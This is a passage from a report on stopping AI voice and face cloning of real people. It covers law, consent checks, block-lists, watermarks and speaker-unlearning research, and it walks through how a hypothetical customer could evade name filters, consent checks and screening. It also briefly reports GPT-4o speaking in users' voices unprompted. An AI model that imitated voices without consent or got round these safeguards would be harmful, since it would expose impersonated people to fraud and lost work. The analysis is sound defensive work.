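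| A stock voice cloned from Nora and sold under a false name | Unclear, because nobody has named her | Possibly covered, if people can identify her |

The last row resembles Lovo's sale of Paul Lehrman's voice under the name Kyle Snow. The word "identifiable" in Tennessee's law might cover Lehrman even if "specifically identified" in the federal bill doesn't. The result also depends on whether a court treats the stock voice or the whole service as the tool. Reproducing one voice is unlikely to be the primary purpose of a service that offers hundreds, but it is the entire purpose of that voice's model.

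The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) reads the Tennessee clause as aimed at those responsible for any AI model or platform that lets users create audio tracks. But the firm quotes wording that refers only to "an individual's" voice. The enacted text adds the words "particular, identifiable" and the knowledge requirement, so it seems much narrower than the firm suggests.

Under the federal bill, a company that isn't an online service owes $25,000 per prohibited product, or the victim's actual damages plus the relevant profits if that is more. For a model that has produced a million clips of Nora, the minimum is 2.5 cents a clip, so deterrence for a popular tool would have to come mostly from the actual damages and profits.

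### Outcome rules and fault rules

The main argument for an outcome rule is that the harm to Nora doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. If an audiobook publisher uses a synthetic voice that her listeners take for hers, she can lose work and control over what people think she has said. An outsider can also check compliance with an outcome rule by testing the audio, whereas evidence of intent is usually in the company's files. Johansson, for example, had to hire lawyers to ask OpenAI how it had made the Sky voice.

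But the harm isn't always the same. Someone who deliberately imitates Nora can choose scripts, titles and advertisements that encourage the mistake. Dana does none of this, and she would compete with Nora for some of the same jobs even without the software. People who favor judging by outcome can answer that Dana's clone could narrate 1,000 books in the time she takes to record one. That seriously threatens Nora, but any good synthetic narrator would pose much of the same threat, even one that sounds nothing like her.

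Fault rules protect people like Dana. The actor who voiced Sky said the backlash sometimes felt personal because "it's just my natural voice", and that people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson. A strict outcome rule becomes absurd if Dana joins the protected list too. Each woman's authorised clone would then count as an imitation of the other, so neither could license her own voice without the other's permission. Giving priority to the more famous woman would resolve the conflict, but the other woman's livelihood would then depend on someone else's career.

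However, a knowledge requirement doesn't protect every human performer. The law firm Dickinson Wright suggests in *Suspicious Minds* that Tennessee's broad definition of a voice could apply to cover bands. A tribute singer knows whom she is imitating and knows she doesn't have permission, so she would have to rely on the law's free-speech exceptions.

Companies can also know in advance how to comply with a fault rule, which requires them not to ask for an imitation and to act on complaints. An outcome rule requires them to avoid resemblances they may not be able to measure reliably. But companies can easily appear to comply with a fault rule, because a casting director who wants an imitation of Nora can avoid writing her name down.

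A rule could require the company to explain the resemblance once a listening test shows that people recognise Nora. The company would have to produce the casting brief, the auditions and the source recordings. If it had kept none of them, the reviewer could assume that it copied her. Dana's contract and voice tests would protect her, while a company would gain nothing by not keeping records.

### Acting after notice

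A compromise is to require a company to act on a resemblance once somebody reports it. Suppose Nora sends the company a clip. The company runs a listening test with people who know her voice. If too few of them name her, the company closes the complaint and explains why. If enough do, its next step depends on where the voice came from.

- If a customer copied Nora's recording, the company blocks the recording and the voice made from it.
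- If the software designed the voice from a description, the company withdraws the voice, whether or not anyone wanted Nora.
- If the voice is Dana's and the records show that nobody chose or directed her to imitate Nora, the company keeps it. It credits the voice to Dana and refuses jobs that use it to suggest Nora.

Removing every voice that someone complains about would be easier for the company, but it would let Nora remove a competitor by sending an email. Mullin describes a similar danger in the NO FAKES Act as a "heckler's veto" over lawful speech. The listening test and the check of Dana's records reduce that danger, though they take time. While it investigates, the company could suspend a designed voice, because nobody depends on that voice for a living, and leave Dana's available.

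Notice also comes too late for some harms. The Sky voice had been in ChatGPT for nearly eight months when OpenAI paused it, and a fake voicemail to Nora's mother can do harm within a minute. Nora also can't report imitations she never hears about. The company should therefore treat a very high score from its own filter as notice, and it should refuse requests that name her or use her recordings even if she hasn't complained.

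## Controls on requests, reference recordings and outputs

Suppose Marcus, a customer who runs a small audiobook label, wants to use Nora's voice without paying for it. He types "Read this chapter as Nora" and uploads twenty seconds of one of her audiobooks. Before he can download anything, the company can check his request, the recording and the finished audio. Each check will miss some imitations that another would catch.

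### The words of the request

The company could train a model to follow a written rule such as "do not imitate a real person without permission". Unlike a list of banned names, a trained model can catch indirect requests. If its training data links Nora to the villain in *Salt Harbour*, the model can refuse to do the villain's voice. But the training data may include very little about an audiobook narrator, so the company would probably have to give the model the narrator's entry in the register.

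Trained models also break their rules sometimes. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports how often GPT-4o followed a related rule against identifying people by their voices. An early version refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, and the released version refused 98%. The released version also correctly handled only 83% of permitted requests, such as requests to name the speaker of a famous quotation. If a rule against imitation failed 2% of the time and each attempt were independent, Marcus would need about 50 attempts on average to succeed.

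A name filter is simpler and more predictable. It catches every request that spells Nora's name as the register does, but a few added spaces can defeat it, as the musicians suing Suno found. It also blocks a novelist's request for audio of a heroine called Nora. If the company instead replaced the name with style tags, as Suno does, the novelist would get her audio, but the tags might make her excitable heroine sound dry and slow.

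Marcus can get past both controls by deleting "as Nora" and keeping the recording. He could also describe her voice instead of uploading a recording. OpenAI offers developers a tool that creates a voice from a written description, without a recording or proof of consent. In its documentation, OpenAI tells customers not to ask for a named person, a public figure or a fictional character. It also suggests describing the voice's accent, age, pitch, hoarseness, pace and distinctiveness, which would be enough to describe Nora. An organisation can create up to 100 voices this way, so Marcus could keep the one closest to hers. OpenAI warns that other customers may generate similar voices, but its documentation mentions no comparison between a new voice and those of real people.

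### Proof that the speaker agreed

Marcus's recording is much better evidence than his words, and the company can ask him to prove that the speaker agreed to its use. The weakest proof is a ticked box. In early 2025 the American consumer group Consumer Reports assessed six voice-cloning companies, including ElevenLabs, Lovo and Speechify. Its *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* quotes Consumer Reports' finding that some services "simply require checking a box". In a complaint about Speechify, the Consumer Federation of America argued that such self-certification gives no meaningful protection.

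Speechify used to let developers submit a full name and an email address as evidence of consent, and Marcus could have typed those for anybody. According to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, the company switched that field off on 23 September 2026 and now requires a verified consent challenge.

OpenAI asks for two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed phrase that begins "I am the owner of this voice" and consents to a synthetic copy. The second is the sample the model will imitate. OpenAI rejects the request if the speaker departs from the script or the two voices don't match. Marcus has hours of Nora's narration but no recording of her reading that phrase, and if he reads it himself, the voices won't match.

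This check protects people who have never heard of the company, because it doesn't depend on a list. But Marcus could clone Nora's voice with software on his own computer, such as ZONOS3-Mini, and have the clone read the phrase. If the phrase is always the same, he can take as long as he likes to prepare. If the company chose a new sentence each time and allowed ten seconds to read it, he couldn't splice it together from her audiobooks, though a fast enough clone could still read it aloud. He could also pay Dana, the actor who sounds like Nora, to read the phrase. The company would accept Dana's consent for Nora's recording if its software couldn't tell the two women apart.

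Even genuine consent may cover less than Marcus wants. Nora might read OpenAI's consent phrase for one audiobook, but the phrase doesn't specify a project or an end date, and a customer can reuse the recording to create several voices. Microsoft has the speaker state her name and the name of the company that will use her voice, which at least limits who can rely on the recording. Neither statement includes the "reasonably specific description" of uses that the NO FAKES Act would require. Nora's company should therefore treat the spoken phrase as proof that Nora agreed, and check the signed licence for the uses she allowed.

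Requiring a new recording also excludes some people with good reasons to clone a voice. Someone who has lost her speech to illness may have old home videos but be unable to read a consent phrase aloud. A dead narrator's family can't provide a new recording of the narrator either, and the comedy podcast won't get Nora's consent for a sketch that mocks her.

### Comparing the recording with a list

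The company can also compare Marcus's clip with stored recordings of everyone on its list. ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* describes a similar safeguard, which detects and blocks clones that "approximate the voices of prominent public figures". An earlier version of the page covered only political figures, including those in American and British elections. In *An update on our preparation for elections*, ElevenLabs says it blocks hundreds of voices and monitors attempts to generate them.

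Nora isn't a prominent public figure, and the page describes no way for her to add herself to the list. On why it doesn't block more voices, ElevenLabs says that it is evaluating others and wants to work with industry partners. It doesn't mention false matches, but they are a good reason to keep such a list short.

Screening should catch Marcus's clip fairly easily. The clip is a real recording of Nora, and encoders are better at matching real speech to real speech than at matching clones to it. Screening would miss a recording of a good impressionist who sounds like Nora to listeners but whose voice the encoder doesn't match to hers. Marcus might also try to evade screening by altering the clip before uploading it and reversing the alteration after downloading the result.

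The screen will also stop some customers from using their own voices. ElevenLabs publishes no error rates for No-Go Voices, though ElevenLabs' *Safety* acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes block legitimate users and miss malicious ones.

A match also doesn't show that the use is unauthorised. ElevenLabs runs a marketplace where brands can license famous voices, and PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History’s Most Famous Voices* reports that its partners include an agency that manages the estates of dead celebrities. A voice forbidden to most customers may therefore be available to one with a licence. Nora's company would have to check its register after every match to avoid blocking her own publisher.

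### Approved voices and forbidden voices

OpenAI found that GPT-4o could imitate a voice from a short clip, and that in rare cases it began answering in the user's voice without being asked. For conversations in ChatGPT, the company trained the model to speak only in preset voices recorded with actors. It also built a classifier that compared the model's speech with the chosen voice as it spoke, and stopped the model if they didn't match.

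An approved-voice rule (an allow-list) and a forbidden-voice rule (a block-list) use the same similarity score in opposite ways:

- Allow-list: release x only if s(x, v) ≥ α
- Block-list: release x only if s(x, p) < τ for every protected person p

Here v is the approved voice the user chose, and α is the lowest score that counts as a match for that voice. The other symbols have their earlier meanings.

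| | Allow-list | Block-list |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for each output | 1 | 1,001 for Nora's company |
| An unfamiliar voice | Blocked | Released |
| Effect of adding a protected person | None | One more comparison, and more false matches |
| Who is protected | Everyone who doesn't sound like an approved voice | Only the people on the list |
| Data the company needs about Nora | None for checking outputs | Recordings of her, or numbers computed from them |

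The allow-list fails if an approved voice sounds like somebody else. If OpenAI had run this check on Sky, Sky would have passed every time, because the classifier would have been comparing Sky with Sky. The company therefore has to compare its approved voices with those of the protected people before launch. Nine voices and 1,001 people require 9,009 comparisons, but the company makes them only once, so it can have people listen to the closest pairs.

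OpenAI reported that its classifier caught every "meaningful deviation" in internal tests. The tests included other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. Many of those voices were probably quite different from the chosen voice, so the result is weaker evidence that the classifier would catch a voice that drifts only slightly.

OpenAI also reported a precision of 0.96 for English and 0.95 for other languages. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real deviations, so about four in every 100 English flags were wrong. That share depends on how common deviations were in the test. If the test had 1,000 deviations and 1,000 normal conversations, and the classifier caught every deviation with a precision of 0.96, it also flagged about 42 normal conversations, or 4.2%. In real use, perhaps one conversation in 10,000 deviates.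 At the same rate of false flags, the classifier would interrupt about 417 normal conversations for every real deviation it caught.

OpenAI didn't publish the mix, so outsiders can't work out the actual rate. It warned that the system cut off some non-English conversations needlessly, even though the precision for those languages was almost the same as for English.

Those figures are for a system that OpenAI is now retiring. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced the replacement in July, with nine predefined voices in ChatGPT and safeguards against imitating a real person. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT’s Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026), the older Advanced voice mode will be removed from ChatGPT's settings on 11 December but will still handle video and screen sharing.

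OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) gives less information about imitation than the 2024 card. Testers tried to make the model clone voices and impersonate people with its surrounding safeguards switched off, and OpenAI reports that the model followed the policy by default. The card doesn't give the number of attempts or any error rates for a voice classifier.

An allow-list suits an assistant, because most people asking about the weather don't mind which of nine voices answers. It wouldn't work for a company that sells voice cloning, because its customers want voices that aren't on the list. Such a company can instead approve voices separately for each customer. OpenAI does this for eligible developers, who can add up to 20 voices made from recordings once the speakers have consented. The company could then compare each output with the one voice the customer has permission to use. If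 Marcus registered his own voice and later got the model to sound like Nora, the company would detect the mismatch from that single comparison.

A block-list check on the finished audio works the same way whether Marcus named Nora, uploaded her recording or described her. If the result scores above the threshold, the company can stop it. The check will miss clones that score too low and any changes he makes after downloading the file. It will also stop Dana and the parody podcast. The check is also weaker on live calls because the software needs a few seconds of speech for a reliable score, and a phrase such as "Mum, it's me" lasts about one second.

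### Faces in videos and pictures

OpenAI tried to apply consent rules to faces and voices together in Sora, its video generator. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly*, people could record themselves as a "character" and control how others used it. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that users could upload pictures of other people only after attesting that those people had consented. Uploaded pictures of people also faced stricter safeguards.

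Actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice appeared in Sora videos without his consent, despite the opt-in rule, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*. OpenAI called these "unintentional generations" and strengthened its safeguards after talks with Cranston and his union.

OpenAI probably could not have enforced that rule as strictly as it enforced ChatGPT's preset voices. A video of a busy street needs dozens of invented faces, so the software can't be limited to faces of approved people. It has to allow unfamiliar faces and check for those of real people who haven't agreed. That requires a block-list of almost everyone alive, and no company has the photographs to build one.

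Some of the checks also used material that could not reveal an imitated voice. OpenAI's *Sora 2* describes classifiers that examined prompts, video frames and audio transcripts, among other things. A transcript records the words but not the sound of the voice, so it would be the same whether the voice was Cranston's or anyone else's.

OpenAI discontinued the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for developers' access, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

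OpenAI has used an opt-out list for still images. Reservoir Samples' *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI didn't want to decide which public figures were "important enough" to protect, so it let people ask not to appear. The list doesn't protect people who haven't heard of it, and it works only if the software can recognise those who have signed up.

### Copies and new imitations

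Suppose one of Marcus's clips gets past the controls and he uses it in an advertisement. Nora reports it, and the video site takes it down. The site can then use a digital fingerprint of the clip to find other copies.

The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from every bit of a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. If somebody saves the advertisement at a lower quality, its hash will no longer match, even though the advertisement sounds the same.

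An acoustic fingerprint can tolerate such changes. It records a rough pattern in the sound, such as whether each short slice is louder than the slice before it (1) or not (0). Real systems use more elaborate patterns, but eight slices are enough to show the principle.

| Audio | Pattern | Slices that agree with the original |
|---|---|---|
| The reported advertisement | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 | 8 of 8 |
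| A compressed copy | 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 | 7 of 8 |
| The same clone reading a new sentence | 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 4 of 8 |

Two unrelated patterns of ones and zeros match in about half their positions by chance, so the new sentence looks like unrelated audio. The pattern depends on the words and pauses, which differ even though the voice is the same. Marcus can therefore get past the fingerprint in a minute by generating a new script.

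Under the U.S. Senate bill's definition, a digital fingerprint must be "unique to a specific piece of material", so that a site can be effectively certain it won't match different material. A speaker embedding doesn't meet this definition because it is designed to match different recordings of the same person. The bill's duty to remove later uploads therefore covers only copies of the clip that Nora reported, and she has to find and report each new imitation herself.

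Fingerprints work well for finding known files. OpenAI used them to remove pictures from GPT-4o's training data after users had opted out. If Nora had opted out one portrait, fingerprinting would have removed copies of it but not a different photograph taken a second later.

Since July 2026, OpenAI has put a hidden watermark called SynthID into supported GPT-Live audio, and anyone can check a file for it. If Nora finds a suspicious clip, the watermark can help her work out which company to complain to, but it contains no information about whose voice the clip resembles.

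### Storing the voices of people who want protection

Nora asked the company to stay away from her voice, but to honour her request it has to store a biometric template of her, the numbers its software uses to recognise her voice.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, one of the strictest American laws on such data, covers voiceprints and scans of face geometry. Before collecting either, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and the person must sign a release. The company must destroy the data once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with it, whichever comes first. Nora can sign the release when she joins the list. If she has no contact with the company for three years, it may have to delete the template that protects her, so it should ask her to renew before then.

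The customers' recordings are a bigger problem. To find Nora among them, the company has to compute an embedding for every uploaded voice. A customer might upload a recording of her sister in Chicago, who has not signed a release. Deleting the sister's embedding a second later would reduce the risk to her, but the law requires the release before collection.

The law is unsettled on when a company that handles recordings has collected a voiceprint. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss an Illinois woman's lawsuit alleging that Meta collected voiceprints from users of its Messenger app. According to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, the two sides still disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her. Nora's company would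 struggle to raise the same defence, because it computes its embeddings to identify people.

Some companies may avoid Illinois. A developer's notes on one voice-cloning service (lidge-jun's *Custom Voices*) list the service as available in the United States except Illinois. The notes don't explain the exclusion, but the state's biometric law is a plausible reason.

A stolen template could also help someone imitate Nora. ZONOS3-Mini can copy a voice from 192 numbers without a recording, so a thief who took templates in a compatible format could clone the voices of all 1,001 people who had asked for protection. The company can reduce this danger by encrypting the templates and using an encoder whose embeddings no public speech model accepts as input. It can't store only a hash of each template, as websites do with passwords, because two recordings of Nora never produce exactly the same embedding,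 and even a tiny difference would give a completely different hash.

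## Removing a person's voice or face from a model

If one of Marcus's requests gets past the company's checks, the model behind them can still imitate Nora. Speaker unlearning is meant to remove that ability by changing a speech model, or steering it as it runs, so that it no longer reproduces a given voice.

Deleting Nora's recordings and retraining the model barely helps, as Kim and colleagues found with ten speakers. Marcus's clip still supplies everything specific to her voice.

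Two cruder ways of making the model forget the ten speakers also failed. When Kim and colleagues reversed the usual training for those speakers, the model got worse at copying everyone, and its word error rate (the share of words that transcription software gets wrong) roughly tripled for other speakers. Another method pushed the model's output for the ten speakers away from what it used to produce, which resulted in mostly noise and a word error rate of 47%. Kim and colleagues think this happens because the model doesn't store a speaker's voice separately from how to pronounce words.

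### Teacher-Guided Unlearning

Their own method, Teacher-Guided Unlearning, trains the model to respond to a forbidden recording with some other voice. It relies on a feature of VoiceBox, the speech model they used. If VoiceBox receives a text but no reference recording, it reads the text in a voice that depends on random noise, so the voice changes each time. To remove Nora, the company would do the following:

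1. Make two copies of the trained model. The teacher stays fixed, and the student gets further training.
2. Give the teacher a sentence without a recording, so that it reads the sentence in a random voice.
3. Give the student the same sentence with a recording of Nora, and adjust it so that its output moves closer to the teacher's.
4. Continue the student's ordinary training on other speakers, so that it can still copy them. In the experiment, about four in five examples were of this kind.

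Kim and colleagues trained VoiceBox on about 50,000 hours of English speech from 7,000 people, then removed ten of those people's voices from the model. They had about 20 minutes of recordings for each of the ten and used five of those minutes for testing.

| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference, ten removed speakers | 0.708 | 0.169 |
| Similarity to the reference, other speakers | 0.649 | 0.631 |
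| Word error rate, ten removed speakers | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Word error rate, other speakers | 2.1% | 2.5% |

For comparison, similarity averaged 0.66 between real recordings of the same person and 0.09 between real recordings of different people. A panel of 25 listeners also rated how similar the removed speakers and their clones sounded on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 4.44 to 1.28. Removing one or three people gave almost the same scores as removing ten. The method also worked for one speaker who wasn't in the training data, lowering the similarity from 0.678 to 0.186.

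Dana, the actor who sounds like Nora, needs the model to keep copying her. Kim and colleagues tested this with recordings of other speakers whose similarity to a removed speaker scored above 0.40. The student copied them almost as well as the original model did (0.622 against 0.637). But two recordings of the same person typically score far above 0.40. If Dana's voice can fool Nora's regular listeners, it may also score much higher than 0.40, and the model might treat her as Nora.

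### Measuring whether the replacement voices are random

If the student always replaced Nora's voice with the same one, that pattern could help someone trace it back to her. Kim and colleagues therefore devised a measure of randomness called spk-ZRF, short for speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting. For each test sentence, they generate one clip from the student with a forbidden recording and one from the teacher without any recording. An encoder computes an embedding of each clip, and a standard formula turns each embedding into a list of positive numbers that add up to 1. They then compare the two lists, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

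JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ / Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ / Mᵢ)

spk-ZRF = 1 − average JSD over all test sentences

M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is 0 when the lists are identical and can't exceed 1, so a spk-ZRF near 1 means the student's voices are close to the teacher's random ones. For the ten removed speakers, Teacher-Guided Unlearning raised the score only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.871, even though the model stopped copying their voices.

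The formula also doesn't separate variety from repetition. Suppose the teacher picks at random between voice A, with the list (0.9, 0.1), and voice B, with the list (0.1, 0.9). The divergence between A and B is 0.53.

| What the student produces | Average JSD | spk-ZRF |
|---|---|---|
| A or B at random | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Always A | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Always a voice halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.15 | 0.85 |

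The student that always uses the halfway voice gets the best score, even though its output voice is completely predictable. Kim and colleagues' plot of embeddings is better evidence, because their student's clips for different removed speakers mix together regardless of which recording it received. A company could check for variety more directly by comparing the student's replacement voices with one another.

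### Steering the model as it runs

Retraining takes time, and Nora may want protection today. In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) describe TruS, which changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while turning text into speech, and leaves its weights alone. They tested it on F5-TTS, which generates speech over a series of steps and runs through a stack of layers at each step.

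1. Before any requests arrive, run the model on recordings of 30 people who haven't opted out, and average their activations at every layer and step.
2. When a customer uploads a recording of Nora, subtract that average from her activations. The difference, rescaled to length one, gives a direction d that represents what is distinctive about her voice.
3. Skip the layers where her activations are unusually close to the average. In the others, select the steps where they are further from the average than is typical for that layer.
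4. At those points, reduce the part of the activation x that lies along d:

x′ = x − 1.2 (x · d) d

For example, if x is (3, 4) and d is (0, 1), then x · d is 4 and x′ is (3, −0.8). The first number, which might carry information about the words, stays the same. A factor of 1 would reduce the second number to zero, and 1.2 makes it slightly negative.

Lee and colleagues tested ten speakers from the model's training data and ten others.

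| Speakers who opted out | Similarity before | Similarity after | Word error rate before | Word error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 0.657 | 0.477 | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Not in the training data | 0.668 | 0.488 | 2.0% | 3.3% |

TruS needs only one recording of each person and no training, and in a separate test it preserved the emotional tone of the speech almost perfectly. But much of the resemblance remains, with a similarity score of 0.477. A simpler retraining method from Kim and colleagues cut similarity to 0.106 in the same test, though it also ruined the model's ability to copy everyone else. Lee and colleagues report no listening test, so it's unclear whether Nora's mother would still recognise her voice after TruS.

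Lee and colleagues also report that the method doesn't degrade other speakers' voices, because the system steers the model only for people who have opted out. This depends on the system always identifying those people correctly. It would recognise them using stored embeddings, but they give no error rates for this step. If the system mistook Dana for Nora, it would distort Dana's voice. Once the company has recognised Nora's recording, it can refuse the request, which protects her better than producing a clone that still partly resembles her.

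Lee and colleagues also rebuilt Teacher-Guided Unlearning on F5-TTS, with much weaker results than on VoiceBox. After 430 hours of training on two graphics processors, similarity for the removed speakers fell only to 0.510, while similarity for other speakers dropped from 0.678 to 0.549. The method's success on VoiceBox may therefore not carry over to the model Nora's company uses.

### From one person to 100

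Nora's company has 1,001 people to protect. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, tested how removal works for 1, 15 and 100 people, using a model called StyleTTS2. They compared two filters with several ways of retraining the part of the model that generates voice characteristics:

- The software filter compares each reference recording with recordings of the forbidden speakers. If any score exceeds 0.86, the encoder's default threshold, it substitutes a recording of somebody else.
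- The perfect filter makes the same substitution but always knows who is speaking.
- Teacher-guided retraining adapts the method of Kim and colleagues.
- Encoder-guided retraining uses voice characteristics computed from another person's real recording as the target, instead of a teacher's output. One version adds a penalty for staying close to a forbidden voice.

The table shows the probability that a random clone of an ordinary speaker resembles its reference more than a random clone of a removed speaker resembles its own. A value of 0.5 means the system treats both groups alike, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

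| Method | 1 person | 15 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Software filter | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Perfect filter | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Teacher-guided retraining | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Encoder-guided retraining | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Encoder-guided retraining with penalty | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

The software filter did protect the forbidden speakers, even though it looks useless in this table. In the test with one person, it cut her similarity from 0.88 to 0.63, as the perfect filter did. But it also cut everyone else's from 0.87 to 0.63, because the default threshold was so low for these recordings that the filter replaced ordinary customers' voices too. A higher threshold might have worked much better.

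Encoder-guided retraining with the penalty worked well for removing one person. Her similarity score fell to 0.48, while other speakers' scores stayed at 0.87. When 100 people were removed, their score was 0.72 and the other speakers' had fallen to 0.78, so the model copied both groups about equally badly. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suggest that the forbidden voices become so crowded that moving away from one means moving towards another.

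The penalty also made speech harder to understand. When one speaker was removed, the word error rate for that speaker rose from 2.7% to 7.9%. When 100 were removed, the rate for everyone else rose from 2.9% to 3.7%. Garbled speech hardly matters when Marcus asks for Nora's voice, since he shouldn't get the clip anyway, but it would matter a great deal to Dana if the model treated her voice as Nora's. The experiment did not separately test people who sound like the removed speakers.

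People outside the training data were easier to remove. The best method reached 0.99 for one such person and 0.81 for 15, but the word error rate for the 15 was 18%.

A replacement voice can also resemble someone else on the list, so a model prevented from imitating Nora may imitate the schoolteacher instead. With 100 people removed, clips made from a forbidden recording had an average similarity of 0.91 to 0.95 to the closest of the other 99, depending on the method. The perfect filter, which always substituted an ordinary speaker, still scored 0.94, so much of this similarity probably reflects how close voices are to one another in this encoder.

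An earlier version of Trachu, Lertpetchpun and colleagues' *Targeted Speaker Poisoning Framework in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) claimed strong privacy for up to 15 people. The revised version is more cautious. That caution is warranted because a score of 0.77 for 15 people means that, nearly a quarter of the time, the removed speaker's clone was closer to its reference than the ordinary speaker's clone was to its own.

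### Requests that arrive one at a time

These experiments removed everyone in a group at once, but Nora and the 1,000 others signed up at different times. In *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied Teacher-Guided Unlearning to VoiceBox speakers one at a time. Removing the first speaker reduced the output's similarity to her voice from 0.721 to 0.164, but it rose back to 0.612 after they removed a second speaker. The later training preserved the model's general ability to copy voices but did not train it to keep avoiding the first speaker's.

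The company could retrain the model for the whole list whenever somebody joined, but it would have to keep everyone's recordings and spend more time on each update. Retraining for a third speaker took 87.5 hours on two processors. Kim, Kang and colleagues point out that it also makes little sense to keep the recordings of people who have asked a company to delete them. Nora might not mind, since she has already let the company store data about her voice.

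Their alternative, CORTIS, needs no recordings of the people it removed earlier. It changes only the weights that matter most for the new speaker, and it blocks changes in the directions that earlier removals used. After three removals, all three speakers had similarity scores below 0.18, though similarity for other speakers had fallen from 0.649 to 0.557. Each removal took about 3.5 hours, so 1,001 separate removals would take about 146 days. The longest test covered only five people.

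### Removing faces from image models

For image models, researchers have mostly tried to break the link between a celebrity's name and face. *MACE* (2024) redirected celebrities' names to general descriptions, such as "Melania Trump" to "a woman". It tested the removal of up to 100 celebrities and checked for side effects on 100 others. *SPEED* (2025) ran similar tests with 10, 50 and 100 people.

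Removing one face from a model can easily damage others, because the model uses many of the same learned features to draw all of them. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) tries to separate what is specific to one person from what faces have in common. When its method removed Bruce Lee, a standard measure of damage to pictures of Tom Cruise was 5.89, compared with 13.11 for an earlier method. *GEM* (2026) tested the removal of Albert Einstein and Angela Merkel separately on FLUX, a newer image model. In one test, software still detected the removed person in 2 of 100 pictures, and retention of three other politicians averaged 90%. With a competing method, the software detected the removed person in none of the pictures, but retention of the other politicians averaged only 31%.

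Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, steer the part of an image model that processes the prompt. The correction is larger for parts of the prompt that point more strongly to the forbidden person, and it leaves other prompts almost unchanged. They removed eight celebrities, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model. Face similarity between the original and steered pictures averaged 0.16 for the removed celebrities and 0.76 for related people, such as Natalie Portman when the target was Scarlett Johansson. The 0.16 average covers only 38 pictures, because it excludes the 21% of pictures of removed celebrities in which software found no face.

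This method can partly detect descriptions that identify a person without naming them. "CEO of Tesla" gave a signal 63% as strong as Elon Musk's name did. If a model had learned that Nora played the villain in *Salt Harbour*, the method might also detect "the actor who played the villain in *Salt Harbour*". But it separates some people less cleanly than others. The directions for the footballers Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi overlap, so removing one could affect the other.

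None of this would help Nora much, because someone who wanted to generate her face would upload a photograph instead of typing her name. Protecting her would require a method that recognises her face in the photograph, which is closer to what Teacher-Guided Unlearning does for voices.

### When the weights are public

If Nora's company publishes its model's weights, its filters work only if the user chooses to run them. Lertpetchpun and colleagues note that the same is true of steering methods such as TruS. Shivam and colleagues recommend their method for hosted services and say it isn't tamper-resistant when users control the software. Changes to the weights stay with every copy, but the removal can still be incomplete or reversible.

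A public model can protect only people who asked before its release. If Nora signs up a month later, the company can remove her from the next version, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

Other developers may also build on the model. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, studied image models retrained to generate pictures in fewer steps. They found that unwanted content can carry over from the original model to the faster one, and even become more common. Their method removes a person directly from the faster model in about 15 minutes on one processor. Cleaning each new version is therefore quick, but somebody still has to do it, and Nora's company has no control over versions that other people make.

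Changing the weights also makes it harder to allow exceptions. The company can switch off a filter or steering on its own servers when Nora's publisher has a licence. But a model trained to avoid her voice avoids it for everyone, including her publisher and Nora herself, so the company would have to keep an unmodified copy for licensed work. If the hosted service mistakes Dana for Nora, Dana can appeal and the company can make an exception, but it can't correct the same mistake in a downloaded copy.

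Kim and colleagues hoped that better removal methods would let developers release more voice-cloning models, many of which remain closed or restricted because of the risk of misuse. The evidence doesn't yet support releasing such a model when a company has 1,001 people to protect. It would be safer for the company to keep the cloning model on its own servers and publish, at most, a separate model that speaks only in approved voices.

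## Testing whether a system complies

Until an outsider tests the controls, Nora has only her company's word that they work. Suppose she and the company agree to hire an auditor. The auditor has to measure how often the service imitates her and how often it refuses legitimate requests. The auditor needs both figures because a service could avoid imitating her by refusing every request.

No standard test for compliance exists. *Towards Responsible Evaluation for Text-to-Speech* (2025) notes that the usual evaluations of speech models largely omit malicious uses such as impersonation.

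### Published tests of safeguards

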